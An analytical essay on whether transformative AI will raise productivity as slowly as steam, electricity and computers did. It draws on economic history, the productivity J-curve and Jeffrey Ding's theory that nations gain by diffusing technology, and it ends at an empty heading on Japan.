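# Whether transformative AI will spread as slowly as steam, electricity and computing

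## The question and the terms it needs

Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to raise output per hour across the economy, because firms first had to rebuild workplaces, train people and invent further products. Economists and governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will take as long. If it does, a country has time to prepare and gains most by helping its firms, schools and hospitals use AI well. If AI spreads faster, the country with the most capable systems may gain an advantage that others cannot undo by learning to use AI later.

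Evidence from 2026 gives some support to each side. AI systems now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Productivity has changed far less. Output per hour in US business outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth in the third quarter alone ran at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, but the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

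Whether productivity has "barely moved" depends on the comparison. Growth is close to its long-run average but well above the 1.5% a year of 2007 to 2019. It is hard to credit AI with the difference. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster trend to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. He doubts that AI started it, though he thinks AI may be contributing now. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also trace most of the pickup to causes older than generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". The think tank CSIS, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that there is a technology boom to explain, because the apparent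 boom disappears after adjusting for hours, and again after adjusting for how heavily firms were using their capacity.

### General-purpose technologies and transformative AI

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave it three marks. Most sectors can use it. It keeps improving long after its first practical form. And it makes invention more rewarding in the sectors that use it, as the electric motor did for makers of power tools and household refrigerators. The third mark explains why such a technology can be slow to pay: much of its value lies in things that other people have yet to invent. (Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which in the names of OpenAI's models stands for something else.)

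Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have all three marks. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving fast, and there is a burst of invention in related products such as coding assistants, search tools and chips. But by their own evidence, most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so adoption so far is wide but not deep.

Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term describes effects, examining a system on its own can't establish that it is transformative. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually defined by ability instead. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also separates three things a forecaster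 might predict: that a capability exists, that organisations have deployed it, and that society has changed as a result. A person can expect the first within a few years and the last a generation later without contradiction.

AI could match electricity as a general-purpose technology and still not be transformative. According to Syverson, earlier general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Some enthusiasts expect AI to raise it by 5 to 10 points, which no whole economy has ever recorded.

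### From invention to diffusion

People who argue about the speed of AI often have different stages in mind. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known statement of the slow-diffusion view, distinguishes four. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns those methods into something people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, including the changes in work and organisation that make the technology productive.

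In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation that shares the essay's title, Narayanan follows software through these stages. The invention comes when a laboratory trains a language model that can write code. A company then builds the model into a code editor so it can work directly on a programmer's files. Next, someone who has never programmed adopts the editor and makes a simple app. In the last stage, people routinely have software made for their own needs instead of buying a standard package, and software firms have changed whom they hire and what they sell.

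Progress at one stage is poor evidence about the next, because each needs its own kind of measurement. Researchers measure the model with benchmarks, the product with uplift studies, which compare people working with and without it, and adoption with surveys. Only economic statistics can measure the last stage. The obstacles also differ. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough to be sold as a product. Users take time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms take longer to adapt.

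Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back invention. In his view, AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. He gives the decades of work on self-driving cars as an example. This argument is weaker for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can therefore practise before people use it. AI has lately advanced most in these fields.

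### Access, use, intensity and productivity

Claims about how fast AI is spreading also mix up four quantities:

- access: how many people or firms could use AI;
- any use: how many have used it at all in a given period;
- intensity of use: how much of their work they do with it, and for what purpose;
- effect on productivity: how much more they produce per hour as a result.

A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but "deployment is not diffusion", as Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after the first release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A good part of the obstacle was having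 to select the models from a menu, and a better product removed it, so the example supports the slow view less than the 1% figure suggests.

The step from use to productivity is a matter of arithmetic, at least to a first approximation:

*gain in output per hour ≈ share of work hours that involve AI × gain in those hours*

Narayanan reports in his slides that some 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that he assumes a gain of about a quarter in each assisted hour. The data are early and use has grown since, but they show that many people can use AI while productivity rises only slightly. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, so it might understate the gain for a firm that reorganises itself around AI and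 will overstate it for one whose staff spend the saved time waiting for approval.

Official statistics may miss part of the effect too. Syverson explains that when a firm pays its staff to redesign a process around AI, accountants record the wages as a cost but do not record the new process as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high later, when the investments pay off. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. In work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that for other technologies this understatement could last well over a decade. Weak figures in 2026 are thus as compatible with large future gains as with small ones, so the J-curve is a reason for patience but not evidence of large gains.

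### The argument for slow diffusion

With these terms in place, the case for expecting AI to follow the earlier technologies comes down to four premises and two conclusions.

1. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity across the economy.
2. The main cause of the delay was complementary investment, meaning the spending on skills, equipment, processes and further inventions that a technology needs before it pays.
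3. AI needs complementary investment of the same kind and on a similar scale.
4. Firms and governments cannot make that investment much faster than they did in the past.
5. Therefore AI's large economic effects will take decades.
6. Therefore nations gain by spreading AI through their economies, and having it first matters much less.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and the second is more open to question. If early users of electricity waited mainly because power was scarce and motors were expensive, the precedent has little bearing on a technology that reaches its users over an internet connection they already have. The precedent is much more relevant if the delay came from having to redesign factories. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI skips the slow rollout of equipment that held back the personal computer and dial-up internet, but they think this has made diffusion only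 slightly faster.

On premise 3, Syverson writes that companies "cannot simply plug and play AI" because they have to train workers, restructure and design new processes. For premise 4, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. But Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a February 2026 speech that adoption of AI "may be much faster than previous general-purpose technologies". He reported that 17% of US businesses used AI in some function in December 2025. That figure counts any use, so it doesn't show how quickly those businesses are reorganising, which is the subject of premise 4.

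Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes defend a weaker claim than conclusion 5. They say the core of their thesis is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and they admit that many readers find this almost tautological. A reader can accept this claim and still expect deployment to take three years. The forecast of decades rests on premises 3 and 4. These premises also explain why news of breakthroughs does not sway Narayanan and Kapoor, since a more capable model would not remove obstacles that lie in firms, laws and habits.

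Conclusion 6 depends on conclusion 5 and on a further assumption about the imitation lag, the time a follower needs to match a capability that the leader already has. Its main source is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) Narayanan and Kapoor draw on. If a follower needs two years to catch up and the technology takes twenty to deliver its main benefits, the leader's head start ends long before those benefits arrive, and whoever spreads the technology best gains the most. The conclusion fails if the leader can do something decisive within those two years. The leader would then gain from frontier possession, meaning control of the most capable systems in existence, whether or not its wider economy used them.

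### Two challenges

The first challenge is that AI replaces skilled labour, whereas earlier technologies equipped it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". Syverson quotes this remark but notes that Amodei has since tried to soften it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines took over from muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and that it is unclear where they would go next. This challenge is mainly to premise 3. A firm does not rebuild its offices when it hires an accountant, and it would need to change equally little for a drop-in worker, an AI system that could take over a human role through the same tools, instructions and channels.

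Premise 4 may also be false, because much complementary investment is skilled work such as writing software, redesigning procedures and training staff, and AI that does skilled work could do some of it. These objections are compatible with AI being a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) classifies AI as both a general-purpose technology and "synthetic labor", which its owners can copy almost instantly.

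The second challenge is that AI acts as an agent, which means that it chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal it has been given. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that it is an agent in determining its own future. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool. An agent's effects need not depend on thousands of firms adopting it, because its owner could set it to do research, run a business or break into computer networks. Conclusion 5 could then be false even if premises 3 and 4 held for every ordinary firm in the country. Conclusion 6 is even more open to this challenge, because the owner would gain just from having the agent.

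AI that improves AI is the hardest case for the view that transformative AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, so better technical design cannot overcome them. But they grant in a note that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Either challenge could succeed without the other, and the two lead to different policies. If AI replaces accountants and programmers but stays under close supervision, and every country can rent it at the same price, the effects may come within years, in which case conclusion 5 fails. Conclusion 6 could still hold, because the countries that used AI most widely would still gain the most.

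## Why steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

Steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity, while computers arguably took less time. The delays had different causes. American manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of the electric motor. Adopting steam engines in Britain required much less rebuilding, but for a long time the engines cost too much to run. Electricity best fits the argument for slow diffusion.

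### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most American factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Pulleys and leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and by contemporary estimates turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Belts ran between floors through holes that let fire spread, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

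Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison first sold electric power. In the early years, they mostly used a motor to turn the shafts they already had. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity was useful there because it could bring cheap water power from a distance. Where a factory already had a large steam engine, steam was usually still cheaper.

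During the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. A department could now run while the rest of the factory was idle, and buildings could take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with a central shaft. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a large saving on power did little to reduce total costs.

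The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Managers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled, and light could reach the floor. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafting, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, in which Buteau summarises the economic historian Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor space. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker collected manufacturers' reports and concluded that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same space, machinery and workers. Early enthusiasts wrote these reports, so they may overstate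 what an average factory gained.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Main use of the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | turning existing line shafts |
| 1899 | under 5% | line shafts, with group drive spreading |
| 1909 | about 25% | group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | group drive, with unit drive gaining fast |
| 1929 | 78% | unit drive |

The 1889 share comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the other shares come from Devine. The last column is less certain because nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine infers the rise of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electricity supply.

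*Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades, during which American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the rate was above 5%. The timing alone is weak evidence that electricity caused the surge, since much else changed in American industry after the First World War. But David also compared industries and found a strong association between the spread of motors on the factory floor and the productivity surge of the 1920s. That is better evidence, though industries that electrified quickly may have had other advantages too.

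### Why owners kept the old shafts

Although unit drive may have raised output by a fifth, owners took a generation to install it because, Devine argues, few of them would write off equipment that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run. A new one would cost $70 a day to run, plus $50 a day in interest and depreciation on the building and motors. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he compares $100 with $120 and keeps it. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way. If the old design would cost him $100 a day to run plus $30 in interest and depreciation, he compares $130 with $120 and chooses the new one. Both decisions are sensible, so the better design spreads only as fast as people build new factories or wear out old ones.

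Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, had a high capital cost. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest work, whereas a motor that drove a group of machines only had to handle their average load. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

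Factory owners also had to wait for other firms. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. Cheap electricity from central stations took even longer to arrive. The share of manufacturers' motor capacity that ran on purchased power was 36% in 1909 and reached 57% ten years later. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and provided the engineering and installation free because, as Devine notes, converting a factory did not by itself make it more productive. A supplier with enough to gain could therefore shorten the delay.

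### Steam was slow because it was expensive

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did little for British productivity until after 1830. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its effect by growth accounting, a method that divides economic growth among its sources. For each use of steam he added two amounts:

*contribution to growth in output per worker = (steam capital's share of national income × growth in steam capital per worker) + gain from cheaper or better steam services*

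The table gives his results in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Part of the delay arose because a technology that starts as a tiny share of the economy can grow quickly for decades without noticeably raising national productivity. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. In the earlier period, income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so this growth added just 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In the later period, that share was 2.2%, and the same growth in horsepower added 0.09 points.

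Steam's contribution to productivity stayed small for decades because steam power was expensive. In a Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds by the mid-19th century, but they depended on better boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. Water wheels remained good value in many places, and steam did not match their total power in Britain until 1830.

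Steam supports the claim that such technologies take a long time to raise productivity, but it only partly supports the claim that complementary investment was the main cause of the delay. Devine points out that manufacturers who replaced water power with steam did not have to redesign their factories on anything like the scale that electricity later required. Railways and steamships were further inventions, so they count as complementary investment, and railways made up more than half of steam's contribution to productivity growth when that contribution was largest. But for most of the first sixty years, the main obstacle was the engine itself.

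Crafts's figures leave out benefits to firms that did not pay for them, such as the gains from concentrating industry in towns. He thinks these benefits were probably larger after 1850, which would make steam's effect larger but would not mean it came earlier.

### Computers and the cost of reorganising

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David, US output per hour still rose by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below the pace of 1950 to 1972.

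US labour productivity growth then rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001, according to Crafts, who used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The contribution of information and communications technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase.

It is less clear that computers were slow to raise productivity. Even in 1974–90 they added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than steam did in any period. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts) suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that all three technologies had big effects after a lag, but that the lag was substantial only for steam and electricity. Solow's remark that computers were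 visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics was true of total productivity growth, which was weak for many reasons, but it is misleading as evidence of how much computers contributed.

The best evidence that computers required reorganisation comes from individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared large corporations in the 1990s and found that computers seemed to earn far more than other kinds of capital. This was suspicious, since firms should have kept buying computers until the extra return disappeared. David recounts that most of it vanished when they and other researchers took into account that the computer-intensive firms had also employed more educated workers, run training programmes and reorganised. It had been a return on these other investments, which nobody had counted as part of the cost of the computers. Such comparisons can't rule out that well-managed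 firms both reorganised and bought computers, but they make it hard to believe that computers alone produced the gains.

David also explains how a firm could buy computers and gain very little. Support, maintenance and learning might bring the cost of owning a personal computer to ten times its purchase price. Writing a business letter now involved company style sheets, file servers and backups, which could use up the time the computer saved. Firms tended to start with the uses that required the least organisational change. Personal computers also replaced single-purpose machines, such as dedicated word processors, and left users to adapt general software to their own tasks.

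The national figures fit the reorganisation explanation less well. Of the 1.79 points that computers contributed in 1996–2001, 0.77 came from more efficient production of computers and related equipment, and the rest from firms having more of this equipment per worker. Extra output from new ways of working should appear in the efficiency component for the rest of the economy, but that fell from 0.61 points to 0.47. The productivity J-curve may explain the fall, if firms were still paying for the reorganisation in those years.

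### The J-curve in a firm of 100 people

A hypothetical firm illustrates how much the J-curve described by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson can distort measured productivity. The firm has 100 employees, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. The example assumes that the new processes are worth what they cost to create, and that output per person is 20% higher once all 100 return to ordinary work.

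| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded new processes | Recorded output per person | Full output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 and 2, each | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 onwards | $12m | – | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third, while full productivity stays level and then rises by a fifth. On a graph, the recorded line is shaped roughly like a J. Total factor productivity, which compares output with capital as well as labour, is also distorted. From year 3 it is too high, because the $2m worth of new processes helps to produce the goods but is not counted in the firm's capital.

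If the redesign fails, the records for years 1 and 2 look exactly the same, but the dip is a real loss. David warned that firms in such a transition spend part of their resources on "blind alleys". He also did not think measurement problems could explain the whole computer puzzle, since productivity was also disappointing in industries whose output statisticians had always been able to measure. Even if the redesign succeeds and better accounting removes the dip, customers still get nothing extra until year 3.

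### Adoption lags across countries

All these cases concern the leading economy of the day. Other countries face a separate delay before a technology arrives. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated this delay for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely between countries and between technologies. Newer technologies arrived sooner.

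Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that adoption lags shortened over time and that poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in when they began to use a technology. But the gap in how intensively they used it widened. A technology can therefore arrive sooner and still raise productivity very slowly. For the same reason, a count of AI users reveals little about AI's effect on output. A trend in adoption lags also does not show how long firms need to reorganise after a technology arrives.

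### What three cases can show

Three technologies are a small sample for forecasting a fourth, and according to Crafts only two of them took long to raise productivity. They also differed in country, century, price and how much rebuilding they required, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

People disagree about which technologies belong in the sample. David's studies of "general purpose engines" include the watermill and the internal combustion engine. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, attempt their own definition and then examine five cases. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas question even electricity's status in their 2004 paper "Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?" The sample also has a selection problem, because historians usually call a technology "general purpose" after it has changed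 many industries, which leaves out inventions that once looked equally promising and came to little.

The length of the lag depends heavily on when one starts counting. In the table below, the lag for steam ends at the start of the period when steam contributed most to productivity growth, by Crafts's estimates. The lag for electricity ends when manufacturing productivity began to surge, and the lag for computers ends when US productivity growth began to accelerate.

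| Technology | Possible starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 81 years |
| Steam | boilers for high-pressure mill engines, early 1840s | 1850 | under 10 years |
| Electricity | Edison's first sales of power, 1882 | 1919 | 37 years |
| Electricity | main parts of a universal supply system, about 1902 | 1919 | 17 years |
| Computers | first commercial machines, early 1950s | 1996 | about 45 years |
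| Computers | microprocessor, 1971 | 1996 | 25 years |
| Computers | mass-market personal computer, 1977 | 1996 | 19 years |

Measured from the earliest starting points, the lag falls by half from steam to electricity and then rises a little for computers. Measured from the latest ones, it gets longer with each technology. Choosing the date when each technology became practical doesn't settle the matter, because Watt's engine was practical in a coal mine long before it was practical on a ship. The end points are also disputable, since steam was already adding 0.20 points a year from 1830. The lag for AI could likewise be measured from the 1950s or from 2022.

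Whether computers spread faster than electricity also depends on the measure. In one comparison in David's paper, computers took 18 years to cover a range that took electric motors 25. David preferred a narrower measure, the growth of motors on the factory floor relative to all mechanical power. It gave 26.2% a year for 1899–1914, almost identical to the 26.4% for computers in 1979–97. But he had to extrapolate the 1997 computer figure from the 1990–92 trend, so the close match partly depends on his assumptions.

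Around 1990, David used the comparison to argue that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. He did not think it could predict the future, and he added that it did not mean a surge must eventually come. He reasoned mathematically that a technology that cuts costs has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. American factories passed that mark in adopting electricity at about the time of the 1920s surge. This supports the modest conclusion that weak productivity in a technology's early years is poor evidence against it, but not a forecast that the gains will take forty years.

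Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed societies very gradually. But he argues that if AI replaced human labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. These suggest a much larger change, though not a quicker one. Britain's efficiency in using labour and capital improved by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, according to Crafts's figures.

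### Plant, skill, organisation and law

The causes of delay are a better guide than its average length, because one can ask whether each applies to a new technology. According to David, a general-purpose technology needs supporting plant and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law and regulation, and new habits and tastes. This list omits the immaturity of the technology itself, which held back steam for so long. *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the University of Sussex's summary of Crafts's 2021 article, includes gradual technical improvement and falling equipment prices among the causes of the lag, along with organisational change.

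The need for new buildings and machines slowed electricity more than steam or computers. How quickly factories electrified depended on how long the existing ones lasted, and on how soon power stations and toolmakers could supply what a new factory needed. Growing industries could electrify faster than stagnant ones because they were already building new factories. Computers needed far less construction, which may be one reason they took less time to raise productivity.

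A shortage of skills slowed all three technologies, though its effect is hard to separate from those of other causes. Steam engineers had to learn to build boilers that could withstand high pressure, and they did not fully understand why high pressure saved fuel until physicists developed the theory of heat around 1850. Factory managers had to learn that electricity was more than a cheaper way to turn a shaft. Computer users had to keep learning new software because suppliers kept changing it. Training can relieve such a shortage. Suppliers can also help by sending their own engineers, as Detroit Edison did.

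Reorganising firms is harder to speed up, because somebody has to discover the new arrangement before anyone can teach it. New firms often introduce it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found that by 1998 US firms founded in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of payroll employment. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms shrank first, and weaker evidence suggests that newer firms later grew to replace them. Firms come and go in every period, so computers can explain only part of this turnover. But the turnover shows that much of an economy's employment can move to new firms within twenty years without any old firm having to reorganise.

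These cases offer little evidence that law caused the delay. David includes property rights and regulation among the things that must change, but gives little detail. The most obvious candidate for a legal delay is Watt's patent, which restricted the use of his engine until 1800. If the patent had been the main obstacle, growth in steam horsepower per worker should have sped up when it expired, but it slowed from 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800 to 3.9% a year over the next thirty years.

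## The theory that nations gain by spreading technology rather than inventing it

The argument that nations gain more by spreading AI than by having it first rests largely on a theory by Jeffrey Ding. Ding holds that a country becomes the leading economy by spreading a general-purpose technology better than its rivals, whether or not it invented the technology. He made the argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

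Ding's claim is narrower than these titles suggest. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an ECIPE podcast interview, he said he wanted to know how new technology had helped Britain overtake other countries in productivity, and was not offering a complete explanation of why it became a great power. He thinks productivity matters for power because countries have usually achieved economic leadership first and then turned it into military and political influence.

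### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding argued against the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country that dominates a new, fast-growing industry (a leading sector) early on earns monopoly profits and pulls ahead of its rivals. The usual examples are cotton in Britain, chemicals in Germany and consumer electronics in Japan. A book review published by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory. Ding's theory differs from the leading-sector theory on three points about technology, and therefore on which institutions a country needs.

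| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | early, while the new industry is growing fastest | after decades |
| Which phase confers advantage | innovation: making and first selling the breakthrough | diffusion: putting it to use across the economy |
| How widely growth is spread | one or a few new industries | many sectors |
| Which institutions matter most | elite research, top experts, protection of secrets | broad training in ordinary engineering |

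Ding argues that a general-purpose technology has so many uses that no country can monopolize all the innovations in it. Builders, schools and hospitals each have to adapt the technology before they benefit from it, which gives rivals time to catch up. The country that gains most is therefore the one that can adapt it in many sectors at once.

A technology used across many industries can add more to national productivity growth than one fast-growing new industry. Suppose a new industry makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity grows by 10% a year. It adds about 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that adds 1 point to annual productivity growth in industries making up 70% of the economy contributes 0.7 points. The result would change if the new industry grew much larger or its gains spilled over into other industries, as leading-sector theorists expect.

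### A broad base of ordinary engineers

Ding considers the decisive institution to be what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a particular technology requires. Even when one inventor designs a machine, the thousands of mills and workshops that use it each need someone who can install it and adapt it to their work. Training also turns what a few experts know into standard methods that an average engineer can apply. Ding adds that engineers need good connections with scientists and entrepreneurs, so that knowledge moves between the people who develop the technology and those who use it.

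These institutions have changed with each industrial revolution. British mechanics attended evening lectures, American engineers studied at new technical colleges, and programmers later took degrees in computer science. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that he does not specify in advance which arrangements will work. Ding concedes this but replies that the institutions have kept the same function as their form has changed, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills. Without a more exact description, though, it is easy to call a country's schools effective just because the country spread a technology well.

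### Iron machinery in Britain

Ding argues that cotton, the spectacular new industry of the British industrial revolution, grew too early and too narrowly to explain Britain's lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) notes in a summary of his book that British productivity and industrial output began to rise sharply only decades after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, dates the real effect on growth in Ding's account to about 1815, after the rise of precision machining and the wider use of iron machinery. Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain sustained higher productivity than France and the Netherlands because it adopted iron, metalworking and mechanisation more effectively on a large scale.

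Britain's rivals had better schools for expert scientists and top engineers. Ding thinks Britain made up for this with a larger number of competent mechanics, many of whom learned their skills in institutes and local societies. In response to the explanation that Britain simply had cheap coal, he points out that the Netherlands had it too by the time iron machinery began to spread.

The timing in Britain doesn't fit Ding's account of skills well. Most mechanics' institutes opened in the 1820s or later, so they can't have done much to start a rise in productivity around 1815. Gao (2025), in a review of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, suggests that Ding should have paid more attention to artisan networks and informal apprenticeship, which made up for weak formal education. A broad base of skill could then still have mattered, but policymakers would have less to copy. By Crafts's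 estimates, there was also little growth to explain before the 1830s.

### Machine tools in the United States

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Germany never did, although it dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the day, and the best American chemists went there for their doctorates. Ding attributes the American success to machine tools, powered equipment for cutting and shaping metal. Manufacturers used them to make parts so nearly identical that any of them would fit any copy of the product, and this method spread through almost every branch of American industry.

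In his book, Ding reports that American machine intensity, roughly the amount of machinery per worker, was over twice as high as Britain's and Germany's in 1907. The number of American engineering schools rose from 6 in 1862 to 126 in 1917. Both figures fit his theory, but neither shows that training engineers caused machinery to spread. American labour was scarce and expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines regardless of how many engineers the schools produced.

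Chemistry followed the same pattern, according to Ding. Although Germany sold more dyes, the United States found more uses for chemistry. American universities such as MIT turned general chemical processes into a new discipline, chemical engineering, whose graduates applied them to petroleum, food preservation and other industries.

Electricity spread too late to explain the American rise. It raised productivity sharply only after 1919, when the United States was already the leading economy. Ding therefore credits machine tools, which inventors had introduced decades before electric power. This matters for the comparison with AI because electricity, the best evidence that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity, did not decide which country led. The evidence for slow diffusion and the evidence for national advantage come largely from different technologies.

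Research on machine tools also complicates the contrast between the United States and Germany. *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* (Richter) found that from 1870 to 1930 toolmakers in the two countries formed one closely connected community and exchanged a great deal of technology. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2016) found that metalworkers in both countries used similar types of machine in the 1930s and 1940s, but in different proportions. The earlier *The Cutting Edge of Modernity* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2003) concluded that mass-production machinery came to dominate American metalworking only during the Second World War, when the stock of machine tools grew by more than 80% in at most four years.

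These findings do not contradict the figure for 1907, which covers more than metalworking. If toolmakers shared their inventions and American firms simply installed more machines, that would even fit Ding's theory. But the later studies make it harder to believe that the United States had completed a distinctive revolution in mass production by 1914.

### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

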